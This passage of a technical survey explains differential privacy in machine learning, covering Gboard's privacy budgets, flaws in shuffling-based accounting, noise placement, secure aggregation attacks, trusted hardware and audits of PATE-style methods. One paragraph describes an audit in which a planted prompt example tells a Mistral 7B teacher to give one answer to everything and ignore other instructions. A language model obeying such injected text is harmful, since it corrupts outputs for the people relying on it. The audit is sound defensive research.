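| Spain, second model | 0.35 | 6.0 | 5.37 |
| Spain, first model | 0.81 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Portugal | 1.86 | 14.9 | 13.69 |

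Stricter limits on participation helped lower ρ. An earlier US English model had a ρ of 1.31, and each phone could take part in its training up to seven times over 2,800 rounds. For the newer model, each phone took part at most twice over 1,360 rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the newer model was just as useful.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 keyboard models with epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69. The models for Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish had the lowest epsilon. For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round, let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, and switched to a version of DP-FTRL with a better noise pattern. Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 reasonable and an epsilon of 1 strong, but by the odds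 formula, an output can multiply an attacker's odds by about 22,000 when epsilon is 10.

McMahan and Thakurta also point out that 0.81 is smaller than the ρ of 2.63 the US Census chose in 2020. The comparison is rough because the first guarantee covers everything on a device and the second covers census answers.

### When the code shuffles and the accountant assumes sampling

The reduction in privacy loss from sampling requires each record or user to enter each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order, because fixed batches run faster on modern chips. Each record is then in exactly one batch per pass over the data, whereas under random sampling it may be in none, one or several.

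Nobody has found a tight formula for shuffling, so many developers shuffle the data and report the epsilon for random sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the true epsilon can be much larger than the reported one. Their analysis covered a single pass over the data, and Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended it to many passes in *Scalable DP-SGD*.

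In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) used privacy audits to measure the problem. These audits attack an algorithm many times and use the success rate to put a lower bound on its true epsilon. The researchers took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and training length from two earlier papers on private image and language models. One paper stated that it used shuffling, and the other's code shuffled by default.

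For each combination, the audit tested a simplified algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to batches of numbers instead of gradients. The attacker could choose every number. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured epsilon was substantially higher than the epsilon for random sampling. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset, with delta set to one in 100,000.

| Dataset | Claimed epsilon | Measured lower bound |
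|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

At an epsilon of 3, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess membership correctly at most about 95% of the time. At an epsilon of 12.73, that limit is close to 100%.

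Annamalai and colleagues also trained real models. With batches of 100, an image classifier with a claimed epsilon of 1 had a measured epsilon of 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the measured epsilon was 0.96, below the claim. The attacker in these tests could insert one artificial gradient into every batch. When the attacker could insert only the target record's gradient, the measured epsilon stayed below the claimed one in every setting. An ordinary attacker may gain little from shuffling, but the published guarantee is still false because it is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker.

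Incomplete shuffling made the leak worse. Some programs shuffle only a small buffer of records at a time. With 10,000 records and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, using a buffer of 1,000 raised the measured epsilon from 0.09 to 0.29. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which raised the measured epsilon to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found about 290 public code files for non-private training that batch before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first.

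*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) noted that many large private training systems still preferred shuffling for speed. Developers can fix the mismatch by sampling properly. Chua, Kumar and colleagues showed how to do this on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines.

Random allocation, another option, independently assigns each record to k of the t training steps at random. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace random sampling. It is about as accurate as shuffling, and its batches stay close to the same size. For Gaussian noise, *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation gives slightly better privacy guarantees than random sampling in nearly all settings with the same noise and average batch size.

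Matching the average participation is not enough to make a scheme safe. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* describes a scheme with the same average in which a record's appearances tend to occur together. It exceeds the bound by a factor of 3.4 after four steps.

### Costs that the total leaves out

Developers usually train a model many times to find good settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best version. The accountant's epsilon covers only one of these runs. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed with a small example how the choice of settings can leak data. They trained a classifier on 40 points and found that adding eight unusual points changed the best value of one setting. Someone who saw the chosen value could therefore infer whether the unusual points were in the data.

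Privacy loss can add up across training runs even when each run is private. Suppose a developer trains m models, each with a privacy budget of ε, and releases the best. The released model is poor only if all m runs go badly. One person's data can change the probability of each bad run by a factor of e^ε, so it can change the probability that all m runs go badly by a factor of e^(mε). With 20 runs at an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon can reach 20.

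Papernot and Steinke address this by choosing the number of runs at random. A poor result may then mean only that there were few runs, which hides much of the difference. With a suitable distribution for that number, the total privacy loss is at most 2ε when delta is zero, however many runs the developer expects to make. They also give a Rényi version for Gaussian noise, in which the privacy loss grows at most logarithmically with the expected number of runs.

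An epsilon can also be misleading if it is reported without the adjacency relation. Gboard's ρ of 0.81 is based on replacing a phone's updates with zeros. Replacing them with another phone's updates can change the total by twice as much. Doubling the sensitivity multiplies ρ by four, so the same model would have a ρ of 3.24 and an epsilon of about 20.5 by the simple formula. The same calculation applies to a person with two phones that both took part.

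Delta has to suit the size of the dataset. At a delta of 10^−5, the simple formula gives the first Spanish model an epsilon of 6.9 instead of 9.4, with no change to the training. But that delta would be about 42 times 1/n, where n is the number of phones in Spain (about 4.2 million). This is too large to rule out an algorithm that publishes one random user's text.

Training a new model on the same people's data adds to the privacy loss from the old one. Google's first next-word model for Spain had a ρ of 0.81, its replacement 0.35, and a model that re-ranks suggested words 0.89. For a phone that took part in training all three, these add up to 2.05, or an epsilon of about 15.8. Each published figure is correct but covers only one model, so none of them is the total for the phone's owner.

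### Whether the budget must keep growing

The accountants described so far assume an attacker who sees every round. When updates stay a constant size, their totals grow without limit as training continues. In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (ICLR, 2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that the total privacy loss can level off if an attacker sees only the final shared model, because noise from later rounds helps hide what happened in earlier ones.

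In this setting, each client clips its gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the model it uploads. Adjacent datasets differ by one record. The loss must be smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change abruptly as the parameters change, but it may have many local minima, as neural network losses do.

One of their results uses a learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the round number. After T rounds, μ is at most √(2 − 1/T) times its value after one round, so it never rises by more than about 41%. With updates of constant size, the usual accounting would give a μ after 10,000 rounds that is 100 times its value after one round.

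The falling learning rate explains this result. The updates shrink while the noise stays the same size, so the squared privacy losses of successive rounds are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sum of this series stays below 2, so ordinary Gaussian accounting also gives a finite total here, even if the attacker sees every round. However, the model learns very little in late rounds because the noise overwhelms their small updates.

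Sun and colleagues also state a finite bound for a constant learning rate. This would be a much bigger advance, but their stated assumptions do not seem to be enough to prove it. Suppose one record shifts a parameter by the same amount in every round. After T rounds the total shift is T times as large, while the accumulated noise is only √T times as large, so the record becomes steadily easier to detect in the final model. A loss with a constant slope is smooth and behaves this way. A finite bound would need a further condition, such as a limit on how far the parameters can move.

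In federated learning, a guarantee for the final model alone would also leave out the intermediate models, which the server sends to clients throughout training. Someone who controls a few phones can save these models. Gboard's guarantee covers all of them as well as the final model.

### What a privacy statement should contain

A developer who publishes only epsilon and delta leaves readers unable to check for most of these problems. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, sets out what a fuller statement should include. Xu and colleagues followed it for Gboard:

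- **Who must be trusted.** The guarantee relies on Google's server to add the noise correctly.
- **Which uses of the data count.** It covers a single training run. It leaves out tuning and the choice of the final version.
- **What the algorithm releases.** It covers every noisy update and intermediate model.
- **Whose data it protects.** The unit is one device, with any amount of data on it.
- **Which datasets are adjacent.** One device's updates become zero.
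- **How the accounting works.** Xu and colleagues name the method and the limits on participation that it assumes, which timers on the phones enforce.
- **The result.** They give ρ, and epsilon at a stated delta.
- **How others can check it.** Google published the core code.

Even a complete statement may make a model look less private than it is, because a single pair of epsilon and delta describes only one point on a curve. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible share of missed members for every false-positive rate. For Gaussian differential privacy it is

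f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where α is the false-positive rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve.

Google's first Spanish model was trained with Gaussian noise, so its ρ of 0.81 corresponds to a μ of about 1.27. At a 1% false-positive rate, the curve for that μ limits an attacker to identifying about 15% of members, while an epsilon of 8.9 alone would allow the attacker to identify nearly all of them.

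Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap for a large image classifier trained with DP-SGD. At a 10% false-positive rate, the maximum true-positive rate was 99.95% when calculated from the model's epsilon at a delta of 10^−5, but only 61% when calculated from the full curve. The curve also makes models easier to compare. In one of their examples, a model with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10^−9 is more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10^−5.

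Publishing a whole curve is awkward, so Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ and checking how closely its curve matches the exact one. They measure the mismatch by how far one curve must shift to cover the other. For the image classifier, the mismatch was 0.1% with μ and 21.7% with a single pair of epsilon and delta. For Laplace noise, μ was a worse summary than epsilon, at 3.7% compared with 3.4%.

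## Who must be trusted, and where the noise is added

Where the noise is added determines whom an epsilon protects against. Google's published guarantees for its keyboard models rely on its own server adding the noise correctly. They limit what people who receive a model can learn about a phone's owner, but not what Google could learn from the updates the phone sends. Here "the server" includes anyone who controls it, such as an employee or an intruder.

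### Central, local and distributed noise

Suppose 10,000 phones each clip an update to a length of at most 1, and the noise multiplier is 1.

With central noise, each phone sends its exact clipped update, and the server adds one draw of Gaussian noise to the sum. DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL normally work this way. Xu and colleagues assume that Gboard's server is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it receives. Even for the two models trained with secure aggregation, the server received the exact sum and added the noise afterwards.

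With local noise, each phone adds the full amount of noise before sending anything, so its owner doesn't have to trust the server or the other phones. However, the result is less accurate than with central noise. When n phones each add independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√n, compared with σ for central noise. Dividing by n to get the average gives σ/√n for local noise and σ/n for central noise. Local noise therefore makes the average √n times noisier, or 100 times noisier with 10,000 phones.

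In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, central noise was about a tenth as long as the largest possible average update. Local noise would be ten times as long as that update. To reduce it to a tenth of the update's length, the company would need 100 million phones in every round.

With distributed noise, each of the n phones adds noise with standard deviation σ/√n to its update, so the sum has the same noise as in the central case. Each phone's own noise is only a hundredth of the full amount, so the server must never see that phone's update separately. Secure aggregation is supposed to ensure this.

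The table gives the epsilon for one round in which all 10,000 phones take part, at a delta of one in 100,000. A single change means replacing one phone's update with zeros.

| Noise | What the server sees | Noise each phone adds | Noise in the average | Epsilon against the server | Epsilon against someone who sees only the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Exact updates | 0 | 0.0001 | No limit | 4.4 |
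| Local | Noisy updates | 1 | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Distributed, with secure aggregation | A noisy sum | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

If secure aggregation failed and the server saw one phone's update with only that phone's share of the noise, the epsilon in the last row would rise from 4.4 to about 5,400.

Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that distributed noise can match central noise for sums but not for some harder problems.

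### Why secure aggregation needs noise

A common form of secure aggregation masks each update with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose Ann's phone has 5 and Ben's has 7, and the two phones secretly agree on the random number 60. Ann's phone adds it and sends 65, while Ben's subtracts it and sends −53. The server adds these and gets 12, the correct total. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked number looks completely random. They can also still work when some phones drop out.

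The total is exact, so a server that already knows Ben's number can work out Ann's. Federated training has some natural randomness, because each phone trains on a random batch of its own examples. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, asked whether that randomness could replace added noise. Earlier work had shown that the average leakage, measured by mutual information, falls as more users join, but differential privacy also has to cover the worst case.

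In one example, the last quarter of the update is all zeros for three users and non-zero for a fourth. The server receives only the sum, but it can still read that part of the fourth user's update exactly, and could do so even if a thousand more users had zeros in the same places.

To avoid this, the gradient from any possible replacement record has to be a weighted combination of gradients already in the data. Otherwise, the new record can move the sum in a direction that no other record could. Ordinary random batches don't meet this condition, because they allow only a finite number of possible sums and a new record can produce one that was impossible before.

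Zhang and colleagues found that if each user weights the gradients by random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the sum contains Gaussian noise. Epsilon is then finite as long as this noise has some spread in every direction, and it falls as the smallest spread grows. But a user with 1,000 records can add randomness in at most 1,000 of the million directions in a million-parameter model. Neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so the noise almost never covers every direction.

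The gradients might all lie in a much smaller set of directions, and there is some evidence that they do as training goes on. Checking this would require examining individual users' gradients, which secure aggregation prevents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users still need to add noise, although they may be able to add less in directions that already have enough randomness.

All of this assumes an honest server and honest users. A dishonest server causes a different problem that affects systems that do add noise.

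### When the server chooses the participants

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues tested distributed noise and secure aggregation together. In their threat model, the server behaves normally in most rounds, so it still ends up with a useful model. In a few rounds, it abuses powers that a server already has in ordinary federated learning, which are choosing who takes part, controlling the model it sends out, and registering fake devices.

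Even if fake devices are a tiny fraction of the whole population, the server can pick one real user and fill the rest of the round with its own devices. The sum then contains only one update that the server doesn't already know. The cryptography works as designed, but the assumption that enough participants are honest is false, and the user has no way to check it.

In one experiment, each round had 50 participants with 20 images each. When all the others were fake, the server could separate out 87% of the target's images, according to the results table (the text says 95%). With ten real users, the figure was 40%, and with 40 it was zero. The recovered images still contained the target's own noise, and only some were recognisable, but combining several noisy copies of the same image made it clearer. The server could also often recover sentences from film reviews.

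The low total noise in the main image tests does not weaken this result. The total noise multiplier was only 0.1, shared among 100 users, which would be a very loose guarantee even if everyone were honest. But each user's share was about 0.01, the same as in the example with 10,000 phones and a multiplier of 1, so the target would have had no more protection there, despite the respectable total epsilon.

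Noise also protected some records less than others. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, so a record whose signal is concentrated in a small part of the update can still stand out.

Boenisch and colleagues worked with public datasets, not a deployed system, and a real attack would need resources and access. They argue that such an attack is still realistic because Google researchers had added 189 artificial devices to Gboard's training for an earlier experiment. They also suggest that a few colluding employees could carry it out, since two or three people are often enough to approve a change to a company's code.

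Distributed noise stops some attacks on secure aggregation. Boenisch and colleagues describe one in which the server sends different models to different users so that everyone except the target returns zeros. But the others are real users, so they still add their shares of noise.

A modest number of dishonest participants also does limited damage. If only a fraction h of the phones add their noise, the noise multiplier is multiplied by √h. When half the phones are honest, the one-round epsilon rises from 4.4 to about 6.6. A developer can compensate by making each phone's share of the noise larger, but no reasonable increase would be enough for a round in which only one phone is honest.

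### Taking the choice away from the server

One defence is to let each phone determine whether it takes part. *Lotto* (2024) does this with random numbers that others can verify, which keeps the proportion of compromised devices in a round close to their proportion in the whole population. If 1% of all devices are fake, a round of 10,000 would include about 100 of them, and losing their noise would lower the noise multiplier by only 0.5%. However, a company that can register as many devices as it likes can raise that 1% and weaken the protection.

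*Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol designed to resist the same kind of collusion and tests it in a simulation with 5,000 clients. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no prominent deployment of the decentralised designs they reviewed. Those designs are more complicated to run, and some had not had a thorough security review.

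Making every device prove that it added the right noise is not enough if the server controls fake devices, because the server knows what noise they added and can subtract it. Users would need proof that the other participants are real, which is much harder to provide.

Proofs are more useful against a server that is supposed to add noise but might cheat. It could draw the noise from the wrong distribution, or make separate draws depend on one another, while appearing to follow the rules. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) presents a framework that lets a verifier check for this. Its main version generates proofs 50 to 4 million times faster than existing methods, but it uses a discrete form of Laplace noise, so the speeds do not carry over directly to Gaussian noise on model updates.

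### Servers that outsiders can check

Google has taken another route, which Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Confidential Federated Computations*. The server still adds central noise, but it does so inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor that Google's newer keyboard system uses. The hardware can also attest to what it is running, meaning that it produces signed evidence of exactly which program has been loaded. The system works roughly like this:

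1. Google publishes the source code of the permitted programs and records them in a public log.
2. A phone checks that a separate key service is running published software. It then encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may use it.
3. The key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list.
4. The approved program limits each contribution, adds the noise and releases the result. The key service keeps a record of how much of the privacy budget is left.

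This central noise protects against the company as well as against people who receive the model, provided the hardware works. Under Google's older system, a phone's owner could, with effort, inspect the software on it but could not check what the server did.

This approach was first used in statistics. In 2025, Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* described it as the first to make all the privacy-relevant server software open to inspection. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reported a production system in which a language model summarises how people use AI tools, and only noisy totals leave the sealed hardware. The system's guarantee covers one upload, so a person who sends several has weaker protection than the stated epsilon suggests.

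The Gboard training system that Daly and colleagues described uses the same design. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) suggested that it could eventually train large language models, but models much bigger than Gboard's may need graphics processors inside the sealed environment.

Training carries a risk that a single table of totals does not, because some methods, such as DP-FTRL, reuse noise across rounds. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns that a dishonest server could repeat a round with different participants, some of them fake, to uncover earlier noise and recover the exact updates it was hiding.

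Google's system limits such repeats. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It may restart only from the state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205. Going back further would let it publish the round 200 model a second time with fresh noise, and two noisy versions reveal more than one does.

Users still have to trust that the chip maker and the company running the service do not collude, an assumption that Cheu and colleagues make. Someone has to read the published code and confirm that it adds enough noise. Sealed hardware can also leak information through side channels such as timing, memory use and the size of encrypted messages.

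Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google show how an insider could use these clues to get around differential privacy. In one example, an encrypted message containing partial totals was 190 bytes if a person's contribution belonged to a group already in the data, and 217 bytes if it belonged to a new one. The insider could tell which was the case without decrypting it.

They fixed this by adding a random amount of padding to each message, calibrated like other differentially private noise. They also proposed a way to randomise when a program asks for more memory. Four other side channels on their list, including message timing and memory access patterns, remain open research problems. Their analysis covers totals by group, so it does not show how much model training would leak.

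A failure would also expose more than before, because phones now send the text people typed instead of model updates. The keys expire after a set time, which limits how long old data is at risk, but outsiders cannot verify that the keys are deleted on schedule.

People who trust neither the company nor the hardware can only rely on full local noise or decline to take part. Boenisch and colleagues recommended in 2023 that users join only if they trust the server. Local noise still has to be large enough to stop an attack, and users rarely control the software that adds it.

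### Who sees the votes in PATE

In standard PATE, a single organisation holds the private data and sees the exact votes before adding noise. The epsilon therefore measures protection against people who receive the student or its labels, not against the organisation itself.

This is reasonable for a hospital that already holds its own patients' records, but it is a problem when 50 hospitals want to act as teachers for one another. Whoever counts the votes would see how each hospital's model answered, and the hospitals would see the patient record they were asked about.

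CaPC (Confidential and Private Collaborative learning) replaces the trusted counter with cryptography. Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *CaPC Learning*, and Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) later audited it in *Auditing Private Prediction*. Suppose one hospital wants a second opinion on a scan:

1. It encrypts the scan and sends it to the other hospitals. Each runs its own model on the encrypted scan, without seeing the image or the answer.
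2. The asking hospital and each answering hospital jointly split the vote into two random-looking numbers, and each keeps one. A vote of 1 for "cancer" might become 4,817 and −4,816.
3. Each answering hospital sends its number to a "privacy guardian", a separate party that adds up the numbers for each label and then adds noise. The asking hospital adds up its own numbers.
4. The guardian and the asking hospital jointly compute which label has the highest noisy count. Only the asking hospital learns the result.

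The asking hospital can then retrain its own model on the new label. The hospitals can use different kinds of models.

Trust is now divided among the parties. The guardian must still be trusted to add the noise and not to collude with anyone. If it shared its totals with the asking hospital, the two could recover the exact vote counts. The proof also assumes that every party follows the protocol, even if some try to learn from the messages they receive. If several hospitals are compromised, the scan and the models stay confidential, but epsilon rises in proportion to the number of compromised hospitals.

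Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested CaPC on ordinary image datasets. With 250 parties and an epsilon of 2, it raised the accuracy of the asking parties' models by 1.92 percentage points on SVHN. With 50 parties on CIFAR-10, the gain was 4.09 points, but at an epsilon of 20, which guarantees little privacy. Running a model on encrypted inputs took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as running it normally.

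*CaPC Learning* presents CaPC as an alternative for small groups and says that private federated learning needs billions of participants. That is an exaggeration, since Google trained its Portuguese keyboard model with about 830,000 phones, though its privacy guarantee was weak. But CaPC also needs many parties. With the same SVHN data divided among 150 parties, accuracy rose by 0.62 points at an epsilon of 3.50. With 400 parties, it rose by 3.87 points at an epsilon of 1.91.

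They describe the need for about 50 parties as a limitation, and suggest that in a smaller group each hospital could split its records into slices and train a model on each. That would not weaken the protection for a patient whose records all stay in one slice. But each hospital would control several votes, so hiding its entire dataset would take correspondingly more noise.

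## What audits measure against the bound

A privacy accountant gives an upper bound on epsilon, and a privacy audit, like the ones that exposed the mismatch between shuffling and random sampling, gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, neither can be improved. If the audit's lower bound is higher than the accountant's upper bound, either the proof or the code is wrong.

### From error rates to an epsilon

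A standard audit has four steps:

1. Choose two adjacent datasets. They are usually identical except for a canary, a record that the auditor designed to stand out.
2. Run the algorithm many times on each dataset.
3. Look at each output and guess whether the canary was in the data.
4. Count the right and wrong guesses, allow for chance, and convert the error rates to an epsilon.

The last step rearranges the limit on attack success from the definition of differential privacy:

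ε ≥ log[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

A matching formula uses the missed canaries, and the auditor reports whichever result is larger.

Suppose an attack correctly flags 535 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and wrongly flags 36 of 1,000 trained without it. The raw rates give an epsilon of about 2.7, but some of that success could be luck. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 50% and the false-positive rate is at most 5%. With delta near zero, epsilon is therefore at least log(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3. Chadha and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm, which would give 10 instead of 2.3. The error does not affect their results, because their own audit used a different formula.

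The number of runs limits what an audit can prove. An attack that makes no mistakes in 100 runs on each dataset shows only that epsilon is at least 3.3, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs on each, the lower bound rises to 5.6. An auditor who wants to confirm a larger epsilon this way has to train thousands of models, which is impractical when training one model takes weeks.

### Auditing PATE and three related methods

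Until 2024, audits of private machine learning covered only methods that add noise during training. Chadha and colleagues built the first audit for methods that add noise to predictions and applied it to four of them, including PATE and CaPC, the encrypted version of PATE in which separate institutions act as teachers.

PromptPATE, like TabPATE, uses the same model for every teacher and gives each teacher different private examples. The model is a language model, and its prompt contains the examples and a description of the task. GNMax picks the winning label. The audit used 200 teachers, all running Mistral 7B, with one private example in each prompt. The tasks were to classify film reviews, news articles, encyclopedia entries and questions.

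For each question, Private-kNN takes a random sample of the private records, finds the ones most similar to the question, and counts their labels as votes instead of using teachers. The audit used a 20% sample and the 200 nearest records.

For PATE and CaPC, the audit used 250 teachers and noise with a standard deviation of 40 votes on two sets of simple images. On CIFAR-10, it used 200 teachers and a standard deviation of 25 votes. Across all four methods, the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 40.

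Chadha and colleagues compared three attackers:

- One adds an ordinary, correctly labelled record to the private data and asks about that same record again and again.
- Another does the same with a mislabelled record.
- The last plants a harmful record but can see only the answers to ordinary questions, taken from a test set.

The attacker limited to ordinary questions matters most for a released student, which learns only from the answers to such questions.

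A thousand questions with ten possible labels have 10^1000 possible sets of answers, far too many to compare between two datasets. Chadha and colleagues therefore audited each question separately and added up the results. Adding lower bounds on ordinary epsilon is not valid, so they used Rényi costs, which do add up. For each question, they divided the possible labels into two groups and measured how often the winner fell into one of them. If this happens with probability p₁ on one dataset and p₂ on the other, the Rényi cost at order λ is at least

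1/(λ − 1) · log[p₁^λ · p₂^(1−λ) + (1 − p₁)^λ · (1 − p₂)^(1−λ)]

The two probabilities are usually very close. If 250 teachers split evenly between two labels and the noise has a standard deviation of 40, one teacher changing its vote raises its new label's chance of winning from 50% to only 51.4%. When the teachers mostly agree, the change is far smaller. Measuring such small differences took about 100 million trials per question.

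Training 250 teachers 100 million times is infeasible, so Chadha and colleagues simulated the votes. They trained the teachers a limited number of times, estimated how often a teacher chose each label with and without the planted record, and drew random votes from those frequencies. The PATE simulation assumes that teachers vote independently and with the same probabilities, while the CaPC simulation gives each teacher its own probabilities. If real votes vary in some other way, the results for these two methods could be inaccurate. PromptPATE needed no such assumption because its language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

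### Which methods leaked most

When attackers could repeat a question, PATE leaked the least relative to the exact limit for its votes, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE came close to the limit. This order matches how easily an attacker can control a teacher's vote. Each PromptPATE teacher in this audit had only one private example, so replacing that example could reliably flip the teacher's answer. In CaPC, each institution's dataset is fixed, so an added record always reaches the same teacher. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, which makes the effect of an added record harder to predict. A mislabelled record leaked more than an ordinary one in PATE, but mislabelling made little difference in CaPC and PromptPATE.

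Leakage was much lower for all three methods when the attacker could see only answers to ordinary questions, and for PATE it was negligible. Teachers tend to agree on such questions, and one planted record rarely changes a teacher's answers to many of them. Chadha and colleagues also searched for more damaging records to plant, but found none more damaging than a simple mislabelled one.

PromptPATE still leaked significantly in this setting, because a planted example can contain instructions. In one attack, the example instructed the model to give the same answer to everything and ignore any other instruction. In another, it listed the wrong numbers for the news categories. Such an example can change a teacher's vote on every question, whereas one bad image among 250 usually affects only votes on similar images.

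For Private-kNN, the strongest attack revealed far less leakage than the formal bound allows. The bound is probably loose, because the published analysis of Private-kNN does not account for how strongly the votes agree. On text data, the measured leakage doubled when the attacker could insert a record with any numbers as its features, rather than a real record with a changed label.

Chadha and colleagues chart these results as epsilons, but the charts are only illustrative. They converted the measured Rényi divergences with a formula valid for upper bounds, so the epsilons are not proven lower bounds. The comparisons between methods and attackers are more informative than the individual epsilon values.

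The most damaging attacks relied on repeating the same question, and the charts show the questions that leaked most, so these results do not show that an ordinary user could extract much from a PATE service that answers questions directly. If the service stored its first answer and returned it each time, repeating a question would reveal nothing new.

### An exact cost for a vote

The audit also found slack in PATE's published privacy analysis. For any given vote histogram, the chance that GNMax picks label c is

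∫ φ(z) · Π Φ(z + (n_c − n_i)/σ) dz

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, and the product covers every rival label i. Computing these chances before and after one teacher changes its vote gives the exact Rényi cost of that change.

This exact privacy loss was below the 2018 data-dependent bound in every test. In the MNIST vote described earlier, 214 of 250 teachers agreed. Switching one of those votes to the runner-up gives an exact privacy loss of about 0.00008 at order 14, while the 2018 bound gives about 0.0005. The difference comes entirely from the bound's proof, because the exact calculation does not depend on any attack.

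Chadha and colleagues did not turn the calculation into a new guarantee. A bound that holds for any dataset would have to cover every pair of adjacent vote histograms, and there are too many to check one by one. Their audit may also understate what an attacker could do, because it planted only one record, whereas a dishonest institution in CaPC could change its whole dataset.

### Auditing a federated model in one run

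An auditor cannot retrain a phone keyboard model a thousand times to measure its privacy. *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that measures privacy during the same run that produces the model.

The auditor adds fake clients, called canaries, to the training population. Each canary picks a random direction and sends an update in that direction, at the full clip limit, whenever it takes part. In a model with millions of parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every real update and to every other canary's direction. If the finished model points even slightly in a canary's direction, the canary's update probably caused it.

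The auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary and the final model. For a canary left out of training, the cosine follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For four million parameters, that is about 0.0005. The auditor fits a second bell curve to the cosines of the canaries used in training, and calculates the epsilon that would make the two curves this easy to tell apart.

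Andrew and colleagues proved that, for a single release with Gaussian noise, the estimate approaches the true epsilon as the number of parameters grows. In simulations with a million parameters, true epsilons of 10, 3 and 1 produced average estimates of 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99. There is no such proof for a full training run, so the estimate may be too high or too low there.

The larger test of the method used a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the 341,000 users took part in one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A smaller test used characters handwritten by 3,383 people, who each took part several times.

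An attacker who sees every round can check each update for traces of the canary and keep the strongest match, while one who sees only the final model can look only for traces that remain there. The table shows the estimates for both attackers.

| Data | Formal epsilon | Estimate, attacker sees every round | Estimate, attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | No limit (clipping but no noise) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
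| Stack Overflow | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| Stack Overflow | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| Stack Overflow | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |
| Handwriting | No limit (clipping but no noise) | 48,300 | 5.72 |
| Handwriting | 33.8 | 17.9 | 1.20 |
| Handwriting | 24.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| Handwriting | 12.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 |

The estimate of 382 is above the formal limit of 300, which confirms that these figures are not lower bounds. It also shows that the attack is strong when the noise is small and the attacker sees every round.

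At a formal epsilon of 30, the estimate for that attacker falls to 2.69. One reason is that the formal epsilon is calculated for an attacker who knows which round the target joined, while this attacker has to search all 2,048. With this much noise, a canary stands out by a little over four standard deviations in its own round. An unused canary's best match across the whole run is about 3.4 standard deviations by chance, so used and unused canaries are hard to tell apart.

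The final-model estimates are far lower throughout. They apply when a company trains inside sealed hardware and publishes only the final model, but not in ordinary federated learning, where phones receive the intermediate models.

The method also works without a tight formula for how often users take part. The estimates rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times instead of once, which supports Google's practice of making phones wait between turns.

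CANIFE, an earlier federated audit, measures the privacy loss in individual rounds and extrapolates to the whole run, assuming that the server samples clients at random. Andrew and colleagues compared it with the one-shot audit on a small image model with a formal epsilon of 34.5. A direct attack gave a lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate of 0.88 was too low. The one-shot estimate of 6.8 is consistent with the lower bound, but the range from 1.82 to 34.5 is too wide to confirm it.

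### How tight a single-run audit can be

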